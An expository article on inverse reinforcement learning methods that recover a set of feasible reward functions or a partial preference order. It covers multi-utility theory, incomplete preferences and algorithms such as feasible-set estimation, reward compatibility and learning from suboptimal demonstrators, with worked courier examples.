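# Inverse reinforcement learning that recovers a set of rewards or a partial order

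## Rewards, preference orders and two meanings of a set

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world and each action in it, and looks for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers also use the name for methods that learn from a person's comparisons between options.

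Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, so some methods return the whole set, or an order of the options that leaves some pairs unranked. A pair may be unranked because the person has one definite reward that the learner (the program doing the inferring) has not yet identified, or because the person has no ranking of that pair, in which case there is nothing further to identify. These two cases are easy to confuse because the output can be the same in both.

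### Decision processes and returns

Most IRL uses a Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step when outcomes depend on chance. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli) uses a finite version. It has finite lists of states and actions, a fixed number of steps (the horizon), a probability for each starting state, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state, though more general policies may also depend on earlier states and actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run.

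Add a reward function R, and every trajectory τ gets a return, the sum of its rewards over the H steps:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} R(s_h, a_h)$$

Some authors discount rewards, shrinking each one by a constant factor for every step of delay, but nothing below depends on this. Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, so researchers usually compare policies by expected return, the average return weighted by each trajectory's probability. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

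Suppose a courier crosses a city. The states are junctions, the actions are the streets leading out of them, and a trajectory is a route. Each stretch of street earns points for speed and safety, and three routes have (speed, safety) totals of A = (8, 2), B = (2, 8) and A+ = (8.5, 2.5). A is fast and risky, B is slow and safe, and A+ is slightly faster and safer than A. A reward function weights speed by w and safety by 1 − w, and w can take only two values.

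| Route | Speed, safety | Return at w = 0.2 | Return at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| B | 2, 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| A+ | 8.5, 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how the two are related. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the usual assumption is that the person approximately maximises a sum of scalar (single-number) rewards over time. The learner then searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Researchers most often model the approximation with Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably.

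The table shows how much the learner's information about w can depend on which choices it observes. With β = 1, a courier choosing between A and B takes A about 97% of the time if w = 0.8, because A's return is 3.6 higher, and about 3% of the time if w = 0.2. A single observed choice is therefore strong evidence about which weight the courier has. When the choice is between A+ and A, the courier takes A+ about 62% of the time under either weight. A+ is half a point better on both scores, so its return is half a point higher whatever w is, and observing this choice gives no information about w, however many times it is repeated.

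Researchers call this condition partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind fit more than one reward function. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or within a stated amount of optimal.

### Orders that leave a pair unranked

A reward function ranks options by assigning each one a number. One can also start with the ranking itself. The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for a given person. This relation is a preorder if it is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). A preorder can leave some pairs of options unranked.

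For any two options, there are four possibilities. If only x ≽ y holds, the person strictly prefers x, and if only y ≽ x holds, the person strictly prefers y. If both hold, the person is indifferent, meaning that x and y are equally good. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable. A preorder without incomparable pairs is complete, and one that may have them is partial. Mathematicians reserve the term "partial order" for a preorder in which no two distinct options tie, but the difference is small, since treating tied options as a single option turns any preorder into a partial order.

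Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases a person may shrug when asked which option is better. They differ in how they respond to a small improvement. If a person is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one, however slight, makes it strictly better than the other. Suppose the courier is indifferent between A and B, and strictly prefers A+ to A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+ over A. So the courier strictly prefers A+ to B.

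If A and B are incomparable, no such argument works. A courier who finds it hard to weigh speed against safety probably won't find the choice any easier after a half-point improvement on each score. Under the small-improvement test, two options that seem tied are not tied if slightly improving one leaves the person just as unable to choose.

### From an order to a set of utilities

Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. A single utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, as the return does) therefore ranks every pair, and it can represent only complete preorders. A set of utility functions can do more. A set U is a multi-utility representation of a preorder if

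$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Under this condition, two options tie if every function in U gives them equal values. One is strictly better if no function in U puts it lower and at least one puts it higher (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015, *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*). They are incomparable if one function in U puts the first higher and another puts it lower.

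The theory of such sets grew out of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. They proved that a person whose preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over prizes) satisfy a few axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking) and a continuity condition. The later theorems drop the completeness axiom.

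Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. The economist Robert Aumann thought all the axioms of expected utility theory described real people inaccurately, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for ideally rational people.

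Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's with that axiom removed. His representation uses one utility function, and it runs in one direction only: if the person strictly prefers one lottery, its expected utility is higher, and if the person is indifferent, the expected utilities are equal. Nothing follows in reverse. (Part of the theory needed repair. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that Theorem B of the original was false as it stood. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger version of his Archimedean assumption, which is a kind of continuity condition.)

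In the courier example, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 jointly define a preorder. Their average, w = 0.5, gives A+ a return of 5.5 and gives A and B a return of 5 each. If both original weights rank one route at least as high as another, and at least one ranks it strictly higher, the average also ranks it strictly higher. Someone who maximises the average will therefore never pick a route that the preorder ranks below another available one. But the average also ranks A and B as equal and A+ above B, and the preorder contains neither ranking. The returns alone don't show whether two routes are tied in the preorder or simply unranked. Evren (2012) writes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that a single function like this "simply extends" the person's preferences to a complete order and does not characterise them.

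Characterising incomplete preferences requires a set of utility functions. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, introduced the modern concept and proved that vector-valued utilities, with one number for each of several scales, can represent preferences that are "not too incomplete". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, then proved what is now the standard theorem for lotteries. The theorem assumes transitivity, independence and a suitable continuity condition, but not completeness. Under these assumptions, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The prizes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does.

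This applies directly to IRL because a policy is a lottery with trajectories as the prizes. It gives each trajectory a probability, and its expected return is an expected utility. A finite decision process has finitely many trajectories, so if a person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the remaining axioms, a set of utilities over trajectories captures those preferences completely. However, a utility over whole trajectories may not equal a sum of step-by-step rewards. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the value of keeping a promise depends on what happened earlier, which a reward for the present state and action cannot easily express.

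The strength of the continuity condition matters when there are infinitely many prizes. A weaker and quite natural version suffices for finitely many prizes, but McCarthy and colleagues showed that in every space of lotteries of uncountable dimension, some preorder meets this weaker condition and still has no such set of utilities.

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, studied orders of options without lotteries and found the conditions for a multi-utility representation "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has such a representation. Finding the smallest number of functions that suffices is harder, and it matters when a program has to learn them.

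A short construction proves this. For each option z, it defines a function that equals 1 for everything at least as good as z and 0 for everything else. If x ≽ y, then x is at least as good as any z that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x a lower value than y. Conversely, if no function gives x a lower value than y, then the function for y, which equals 1 at y, must also equal 1 at x, which means x ≽ y.

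For the courier's three routes, with A+ above A and B unranked against both, this yields three functions: one gives 1 to A and A+, another gives 1 to A+ alone, and the third gives 1 to B alone. Together they reproduce the order exactly, but they are clearly not the courier's values. The existence of a representing set is therefore weak evidence about a person's psychology. The ordinal theorem does not show that a person "has" the two rewards at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8.

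In the classical theory, which uses one utility function, the preference order determines that function except for its zero point and unit. When a set of expected utilities represents the order, the order determines less about the set, but exactly how much is known. Dubra and colleagues proved a uniqueness result, and McCarthy and colleagues gave it a more abstract form. Suppose we extend a representing set by adding all constant functions, then every sum of members with non-negative weights, and finally the limits of such sums. Two sets represent the same preorder exactly when their extensions are equal.

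So adding w = 0.5 to the courier's set {0.2, 0.8} does not change the order, since its reward is the average of the two already there. The whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8 also defines the same order as {0.2, 0.8}. Adding w = 0.9 does change the order. A route with scores (7, 7) has a return of 7 under every weight, which beats A at w = 0.2 and, narrowly, at w = 0.8. At w = 0.9, A has the higher return, 7.4, so the set that includes 0.9 no longer ranks the two routes.

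### Why take incomplete preference seriously

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from value pluralism, the view that people care about several things with no common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedoms. They argue that the options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either of them better. The person then has what they call a preferential gap, which means neither preferring one option nor being indifferent between them. A scalar reward cannot express this, for the reason given above about numbers. Replacing step-by-step rewards with utilities over whole histories does not help, since a utility is still one number. On this view, a utility function at best approximates human preferences.

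In the model of Nishimura and Ok (2018), a complete record of choices is no evidence that the preferences behind it are complete. This matters because someone could deny that such gaps exist on the grounds that people do choose. The emigrant either goes or stays, so a learner that watches will see a choice and never a gap. Nishimura and Ok's *Preference Structures* accepts this observation but describes a person with two relations. The first covers the comparisons the person is sure of, such as $10 over $5. It is transitive but may be incomplete, and nobody can observe it directly. The second records what the person picks from each pair when made to choose. It is complete more or less by construction, and it may contain cycles, with x over y, y over z and z over x, because some of the picks were hard.

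Gaps can also arise in a more ordinary way, when the "person" is a group such as a family or a board of directors. An order that includes only the comparisons on which all members agree will usually leave many pairs unranked.

Some people who cannot say which option is better surely have not thought about it enough, but it is not obvious how this could explain every case, and experimenters have reported incomplete preferences in the laboratory. Drago and colleagues think incomparable pairs are common when people give feedback on trajectories, and find it surprising that existing work overlooks them. They model the feedback as a partial preorder from the outset. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues readily admit, though, that a scalar reward function is compact and gives guidance in new situations, unlike a long list of comparisons.

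### Two couriers, one set

Sets of rewards thus arise in IRL, because behaviour underdetermines the reward, and in decision theory, because a single utility cannot represent an incomplete preference. In either case, the condition in the multi-utility formula turns the set into an order, called the unanimity order, which ranks a pair only where all the rewards in the set agree.

Person U and Person I are both couriers. Person U has a single reward, with w equal to 0.2 or 0.8, and the learner does not know which. Person I has both rewards, and no fact about Person I settles how to trade one off against the other. For each of them, the learner holds the set {0.2, 0.8}, and the unanimity order puts A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both. The two orders are therefore identical.

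Improving A to A+ does not show who lacks a ranking of A and B either. A+ and B remain unranked in both orders, which shows only that A and B are not tied under the set.

But courier U, unlike courier I, has a firm preference between A and B, with a gap of 3.6 points in one direction or the other. A learner that sends U down the wrong route makes a mistake by U's own standard, and one good question could have prevented it. Courier I has no answer to that question. If the learner keeps asking until courier I picks a route, then adopts the weight that fits the choice, it attributes to the courier a trade-off that the courier never had.

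Probabilities over the weights make sense for U but not for I. If the learner becomes 90% confident that U's weight is 0.8, it can average over its uncertainty, which gives A an expected value of 6.44 and B an expected value of 3.56, and act on those values. Because the rewards are linear in w, averaging them in the same way for I, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, would be the same as giving I the single weight 0.74. That would set a precise exchange rate between speed and safety, which I doesn't have.

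The uniqueness result also applies differently to I and U. Adding w = 0.5 to I's set does not change I's preferences, because when a set represents an incomplete preference, only the order it generates matters. Adding it to U's set introduces a new hypothesis, under which A and B are exactly tied and A+ beats B. The individual members of a set therefore matter when it represents what the learner does not know.

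Some cases do not fit clearly into either meaning. Nishimura and Ok offer a "multi-selves" interpretation of incomplete preference, in which a person contains several selves with different rankings and is sure only of what they all agree on. In one of their examples, the person does not know which ranking will be relevant at the time of consumption. This uncertainty is the person's rather than the learner's, and observing more present choices may not remove it. Evren compares someone who fits the theorem of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition of distinct individuals who follow the Pareto rule, under which one option beats another if no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Person I is closer to this coalition.

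The two conditions can also occur together. A learner may be sure that a courier has an incomplete preference but unsure which one. If the courier's set is {0.2, 0.8}, A and B are incomparable. If it is {0.6, 0.8}, A scores higher under both rewards, by 5.6 to 4.4 at the lower weight. A learner that cannot tell these two sets apart does not know whether the courier ranks A above B, and pooling all the weights into one set would leave the pair unranked without recording why.

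## How the set of rewards that fits demonstrations is computed

The learner in the courier example started with a shortlist of two weights. Usually the learner has no shortlist and has to work out which of all possible reward functions fit the behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case, rewards depend only on the state and the demonstrator takes the same action, a₁, everywhere. (Relabelling the actions in each state makes this true of any policy that never randomises.) With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value V(s) is the expected discounted return of starting in state s and following the demonstrator's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

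$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Since V is a linear function of the rewards, these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. They can be solved by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as a key issue, and suggested heuristics for picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Many later researchers also proposed rules for picking one reward. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) instead studied the whole set of solutions.

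### A formula for every reward that fits

From here on, rewards may depend on the action too. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the gain from that single departure. A reward function is feasible exactly when

- A(s, a) = 0 for every action the demonstrator sometimes takes in s, and
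- A(s, a) ≤ 0 for every action the demonstrator never takes in s.

This description is implicit, because someone has to propose a reward and compute its values before checking it. Metelli and colleagues derived an explicit formula that generates the feasible rewards directly. By definition, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward R(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting V(s) from both sides and rearranging gives R(s, a) as the advantage, plus V(s), minus γ times the expected next value. The advantage is zero on chosen actions and some number −ζ(s, a) ≤ 0 on the others, so

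$$R(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ never chosen in } s] \;+\; V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Conversely, for any function V and any non-negative penalties ζ, the formula produces a reward whose value function is V and whose advantages are zero on the actions the demonstrated policy chooses and −ζ on the rest. That policy is therefore optimal for this reward.

The terms in V are known as reward shaping. Along any trajectory that continues indefinitely, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) equals the value of the starting state, because each later value is added once and subtracted once. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the returns differ only because of the penalties. Shaping is one of several changes to a reward that leave optimal behaviour unchanged.

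Suppose a courier at junction 1 or 2 can either stay or move to the other junction at each step. The demonstrator moves from 1 to 2 and stays at 2. With γ = 1/2, the formula yields infinitely many rewards, including these four.

| Feasible reward | V(1), V(2) | Penalties: stay at 1, move from 2 | Move from 1 | Stay at 1 | Stay at 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
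| Pays for staying at 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Punishes departures | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pays for the trip to 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The constant reward belongs to the set because every policy collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the courier's. The same argument works for any constant in any decision process, so demonstrations of optimal behaviour can never rule out constant rewards.

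In the other rows, one courier wants to be at junction 2, another just follows a rule, and a third likes the trip but doesn't care about the destination. The formula has four free numbers here, two values and two penalties, and there are four rewards to find, so the demonstration doesn't determine any of the rewards or any exact relation between them. It only requires the two penalties to be non-negative.

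Many rewards remain feasible because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, watching an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the other actions are. This matters in practice when the learner reuses the reward in a new environment, where different feasible rewards may lead to different policies. Metelli and colleagues had to assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. One way to address this is to watch the same expert in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose among environments with different transition probabilities. The learner first cycles through them to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

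### Estimating the set from samples

So far the learner has known the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. If it estimates them, the feasible set it computes is also an estimate, and Metelli and colleagues bounded its error. For every reward in the true set, some reward in the estimated set differs from it at (s, a) by at most the sum of two terms. One is the penalty ζ(s, a), which is included only if the learner wrongly estimates that the expert takes a in s. The other is γ times the error in the expected value of the next state.

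If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one observation per state removes the error in the estimated policy. The error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

In a good estimate, every truly feasible reward has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set has a close counterpart in the true set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) compares the first condition to recall and the second to precision. Without the second condition, a learner could succeed by returning every possible reward.

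Lindner and colleagues first considered a learner that can query a simulator about any state and action. If the learner spreads its queries evenly, it needs at most about H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for horizon H, maximum reward R, S states, A actions and error ε. Halving the error roughly quadruples this bound.

The paper's main algorithm, AceIRL, has no such simulator and must explore the environment to learn about it. In the paper's example, a human may prefer a treasure but recommend a path to something else because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that knows only the recommendation could easily conclude that the human prefers the other thing. In the worst case, AceIRL needs no more samples, up to minor factors, than active learning with a simulator.

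Often the learner has only recorded trajectories and cannot query or explore. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) noted that the earlier definition of the feasible set requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. They require only that the expert's policy has the highest expected return from the starting distribution. The resulting set is at least as large as the earlier one, and the learner no longer needs to know what the expert would do in unvisited states.

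To find the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the learner needs to know where untried actions lead, and more recordings of the same kind cannot show this. The algorithm PIRLO therefore estimates two sets that the data can determine. One is the largest such set inside the feasible set, and the other is the smallest such set that contains it. With high probability, the inner estimate contains only feasible rewards and the outer estimate contains all of them. The outer estimate suits a learner that must not rule out the person's actual reward.

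### Reward compatibility

The formula is practical for a few hundred states, but driving or flying a helicopter involves far more. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) found that no existing algorithm for estimating the full set could handle large state spaces. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) traced the problem to the feasible set itself, proving that any algorithm that reliably estimates the set must, in the worst case, observe the expert at least once in every state. This holds even in linear decision processes, where a short list of features determines both rewards and transitions and ordinary reinforcement learning is efficient.

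The proof uses a one-step problem with S states and two actions. In every state, action a₁ has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, and a₂ has reward 0. If the expert takes a₁ in every state, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes a₂ in one state and a₁ in the rest, only θ = 0 is feasible, because the same θ has to make both choices optimal. A learner that has not checked every state cannot determine which set is correct.

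The example also shows how brittle a yes-or-no criterion is. With a million equally likely states and θ = 1, one wrong action costs the expert a millionth of a point on average, yet it removes every reward except zero. Lazzati and colleagues replace the criterion with a degree of incompatibility, which is the amount of expected return the expert loses under a candidate reward:

$$\bar{C}(R) = \max_{\pi} J^{\pi}(R) - J^{\pi_E}(R),$$

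where J is expected return and π_E is the expert's policy. The feasible set consists of the rewards with zero incompatibility.

In their illustration, an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Neither is feasible, but their incompatibilities are 0.01 and 1, so the first explains the expert's choice much better. Swapping the cake's and soup's scores in the first reward leaves its incompatibility at 0.01, because choosing the muffin gives no evidence about which of the other two the expert prefers.

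The CATY-IRL algorithm checks proposed rewards rather than listing the whole set, which is infinite. It first explores the environment without a reward, so that it can later estimate the best achievable return under any proposed reward. It then estimates the expert's return by averaging the proposed reward over the expert's recorded trajectories. Subtracting the expert's return from the best achievable return gives the reward's estimated incompatibility, and the algorithm accepts the reward if this is below a threshold.

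In linear decision processes with d features, the exploration takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. However, any threshold above zero admits rewards outside the feasible set, and estimation errors can put rewards near the threshold on the wrong side. Raising the threshold slightly avoids rejecting good rewards, and lowering it avoids accepting bad ones.

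### Demonstrators who make mistakes

An expert's mistakes can be informative if the learner knows roughly how large they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider one optimal expert and several weaker ones, as in a racing team with professional and junior drivers. For each weaker expert i, the learner knows an upper bound ξᵢ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal one, from any starting state.

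In the paper's two-state example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ in one state and a weaker expert takes A₂ there, while both behave identically in the other state. The optimal expert's choice implies that A₁ earns at least as much as A₂, and the weaker expert's bound means that A₁ earns at most ξ more. In the explicit formula, each weaker expert puts an upper limit on the penalties ζ for actions that it takes and the optimal expert never takes.

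If both experts are deterministic, the limit on the penalty is ξ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty could otherwise be as high as 10, so ξ = 0.5 excludes most of that range. A weaker expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one or if its bound is very loose. The learner also has to sample the weaker experts' policies, which takes many more samples if they randomise and choose some actions only rarely.

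Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert altogether. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure d, which gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state and action. The shares add up to 1, and the policy's expected return, up to a constant factor, is the sum of rewards weighted by these shares, R·d. The set Φ of all achievable occupancy measures is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The loss of a policy under a reward is

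$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(R,d) = \max_{\tilde d \in \Phi} R\cdot \tilde d - R\cdot d.$$

Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ. The demonstrator's feasible set contains every reward under which the demonstrator loses at most εₖ, and the joint feasible set is the intersection of these sets. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1. The joint set is a polytope, so linear programming can search it.

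The intersection of the demonstrators' reward sets can shrink but never grow as demonstrators are added. It shrinks if and only if, under some reward still in the set, the new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than its bound allows. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If the earlier demonstrators together visited n state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, any bound below α/n removes at least one reward. The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/n to every visited pair and zero to all others. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by α/n.

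It is harder to tell whether the set approaches the one that an unobserved optimal demonstrator would give. Kim and colleagues measure the gap by the largest loss of the optimal policy d* under any reward still in the set. They prove two bounds, assuming in both cases that the declared levels do not exclude the true rewards.

One bound on the gap relies on having good demonstrators. For any weighted average of their occupancy measures, the gap is at most the sum of absolute differences between that average and d*, plus the average of their declared bounds under the same weights. Several demonstrators together can therefore give a small bound even if none of them does alone.

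The other bound relies on coverage and doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Suppose d* loses more than δ under some wrong reward. The theorem requires a correct reward under which some demonstrator's loss is already within δ of the declared limit. Changing from the correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the return of d* by more than it raises that demonstrator's return. The demonstrator's loss then exceeds the limit under the wrong reward, which excludes that reward. If every such wrong reward can be excluded this way, the gap is at most δ.

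Kim and colleagues compare their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward by making the demonstrated choices as probable as possible under Boltzmann rationality. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99% of the time, with a declared bound of 0.01. Many others always take the worse one, with a declared bound of 1, which rules out no rewards. In the joint feasible set, the worse action's reward can exceed the better one's by at most about 0.01. The maximum-entropy fit gives the worse action a much higher reward if enough demonstrators take it.

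Kim and colleagues first tested a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, some of them useful as shortcuts. In one version, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. They sampled 100 trajectories per demonstrator, learned a reward, and measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under that reward. The table gives averages over 20 random maps, where lower is better.

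| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, twenty poor demonstrators with different knowledge were nearly enough for the feasible-set method but almost useless for maximum entropy.

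In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The test was how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five, and averaged 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% the paper gives for a constant reward.

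Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so they provide good evidence about combining partial knowledge but little about whether declaring different bounds for different people helps. They also evaluated a single reward from the set, the one under which the demonstrators outperformed a poor baseline policy by the widest margin.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance. Bounds that are too tight are hard to detect from the set alone. The constant reward satisfies every bound, so the intersection is never empty, even if the bounds exclude the true reward.

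### The order that a feasible set induces

A feasible set gives a unanimity order of policies, which we can work out exactly for one optimal demonstrator with occupancy measure d_E. A reward R is feasible when R·(d − d_E) ≤ 0 for every d in Φ. The set of all such R is the normal cone to Φ at d_E. Kim and colleagues' feasible set is the part of this cone with non-negative rewards that sum to 1. This restriction does not affect the order, because adding a constant and rescaling by a positive factor can turn any reward in the cone into one in the restricted set. Adding a constant changes every policy's return by the same amount, and rescaling multiplies every return by the same positive factor, so both preserve how the reward ranks policies.

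The tangent cone T at d_E contains every direction that leads from d_E to another point of Φ, stretched or shrunk by any non-negative factor:

$$T = \{\, t\,(d'' - d_E) : d'' \in \Phi,\ t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

By definition, every feasible reward satisfies R·x ≤ 0 for every x in T. A standard result on convex cones, the bipolar theorem, supplies the converse: if R·x ≤ 0 for every feasible R, then x is in T. Now apply this to two policies d and d′. The unanimity order ranks d at least as high as d′ when R·(d′ − d) ≤ 0 for every feasible R, so

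$$d \succsim d' \iff d' - d \in T.$$

In words, d ranks at least as high as d′ exactly when the step from d to d′ is, up to scale, a step from the demonstrator's policy to some other achievable policy.

A step away from d_E must stay consistent with the transition probabilities and cannot reduce a share of time that is already zero, but it is otherwise unrestricted. So d ranks at least as high as d′ exactly when d′ spends at least as much time as d on every state-action pair that the demonstrator never visits. The explicit formula gives the same result when the demonstrator visits every state, because a policy's return is then a constant minus the penalties weighted by how often the policy incurs them, and the penalties can be any non-negative numbers.

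The earlier example of the muffin, the cake and the soup has one state with three actions. The muffin ranks above both of the others. Cake and soup are unranked because a step from one to the other would reduce a share that is already zero, since the expert eats neither, so the step is not in the tangent cone in either direction. The rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) for muffin, cake and soup are both feasible, and they give cake and soup opposite orders.

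With two states, there are more policies to rank. The courier now starts at junction 1 or 2 with equal probability, and γ is still 1/2. The demonstrator never stays at 1 and never moves from 2. These are the discounted shares of time that four policies spend staying at 1 and moving from 2.

| Policy | Stay at 1 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0 |
| Deviates at 1 only | 0.5 | 0 |
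| Deviates at 2 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deviates at both | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The demonstrator's policy ranks above the other three. The policy that deviates only at junction 1 ranks above the one that deviates at both junctions, because it has the smaller share in each column. The step between these two policies equals the step from the demonstrator's policy to one that tosses a fair coin at every junction, so it lies in the tangent cone. The policy that deviates only at junction 1 and the one that deviates only at junction 2 are unranked relative to each other, because the demonstration gives no evidence about which deviation is worse.

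Adding a deviation can improve a policy. In the table, deviating only at junction 2 and deviating at both junctions are unranked. A courier who deviates only at 2 keeps returning there and leaving again, while one who also deviates at 1 gets stuck at 1 and leaves 2 at most once. If leaving 2 is very bad and staying at 1 is nearly harmless, deviating at both is better than deviating only at 2.

Weaker demonstrators shrink the feasible set, but upper bounds on their losses alone do not fill in any of the missing rankings. Multiplying any reward that is feasible for the optimal expert by a small enough positive number shrinks all the losses until they satisfy Poiani and colleagues' bounds, and it leaves every comparison the same. Every ranking that was possible before is therefore still possible, so the unanimity order is unchanged. The bounds do limit the loss from a wrong choice, which matters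 for policies that guard against the worst reward in the set.

The effect is stronger when no expert is optimal. If every declared bound is above zero, Kim and colleagues' joint set contains the constant reward plus a small amount of any other reward. Their unanimity order then cannot rank any two policies with different occupancy measures. For the same reason, their gap cannot reach zero while all the bounds are positive, except in trivial problems. A positive threshold in reward compatibility also admits these nearly constant rewards.

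New rankings require evidence that something is worse by at least a certain amount. Suppose the muffin is optimal, the cake is at most 0.1 worse than the muffin, and the soup is at least 0.3 worse. Then the cake ranks above the soup. Kim and colleagues allow such evidence as comparisons in which one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated margin.

Picking a single reward from the set also removes the gaps, but without evidence. Given the muffin demonstration and a baseline that chooses at random, Kim and colleagues' selection rule assigns a reward of 1 to the muffin and 0 to both the cake and the soup. A learner that keeps only this reward will treat the diner as indifferent between cake and soup, although it has never seen the diner choose between them.

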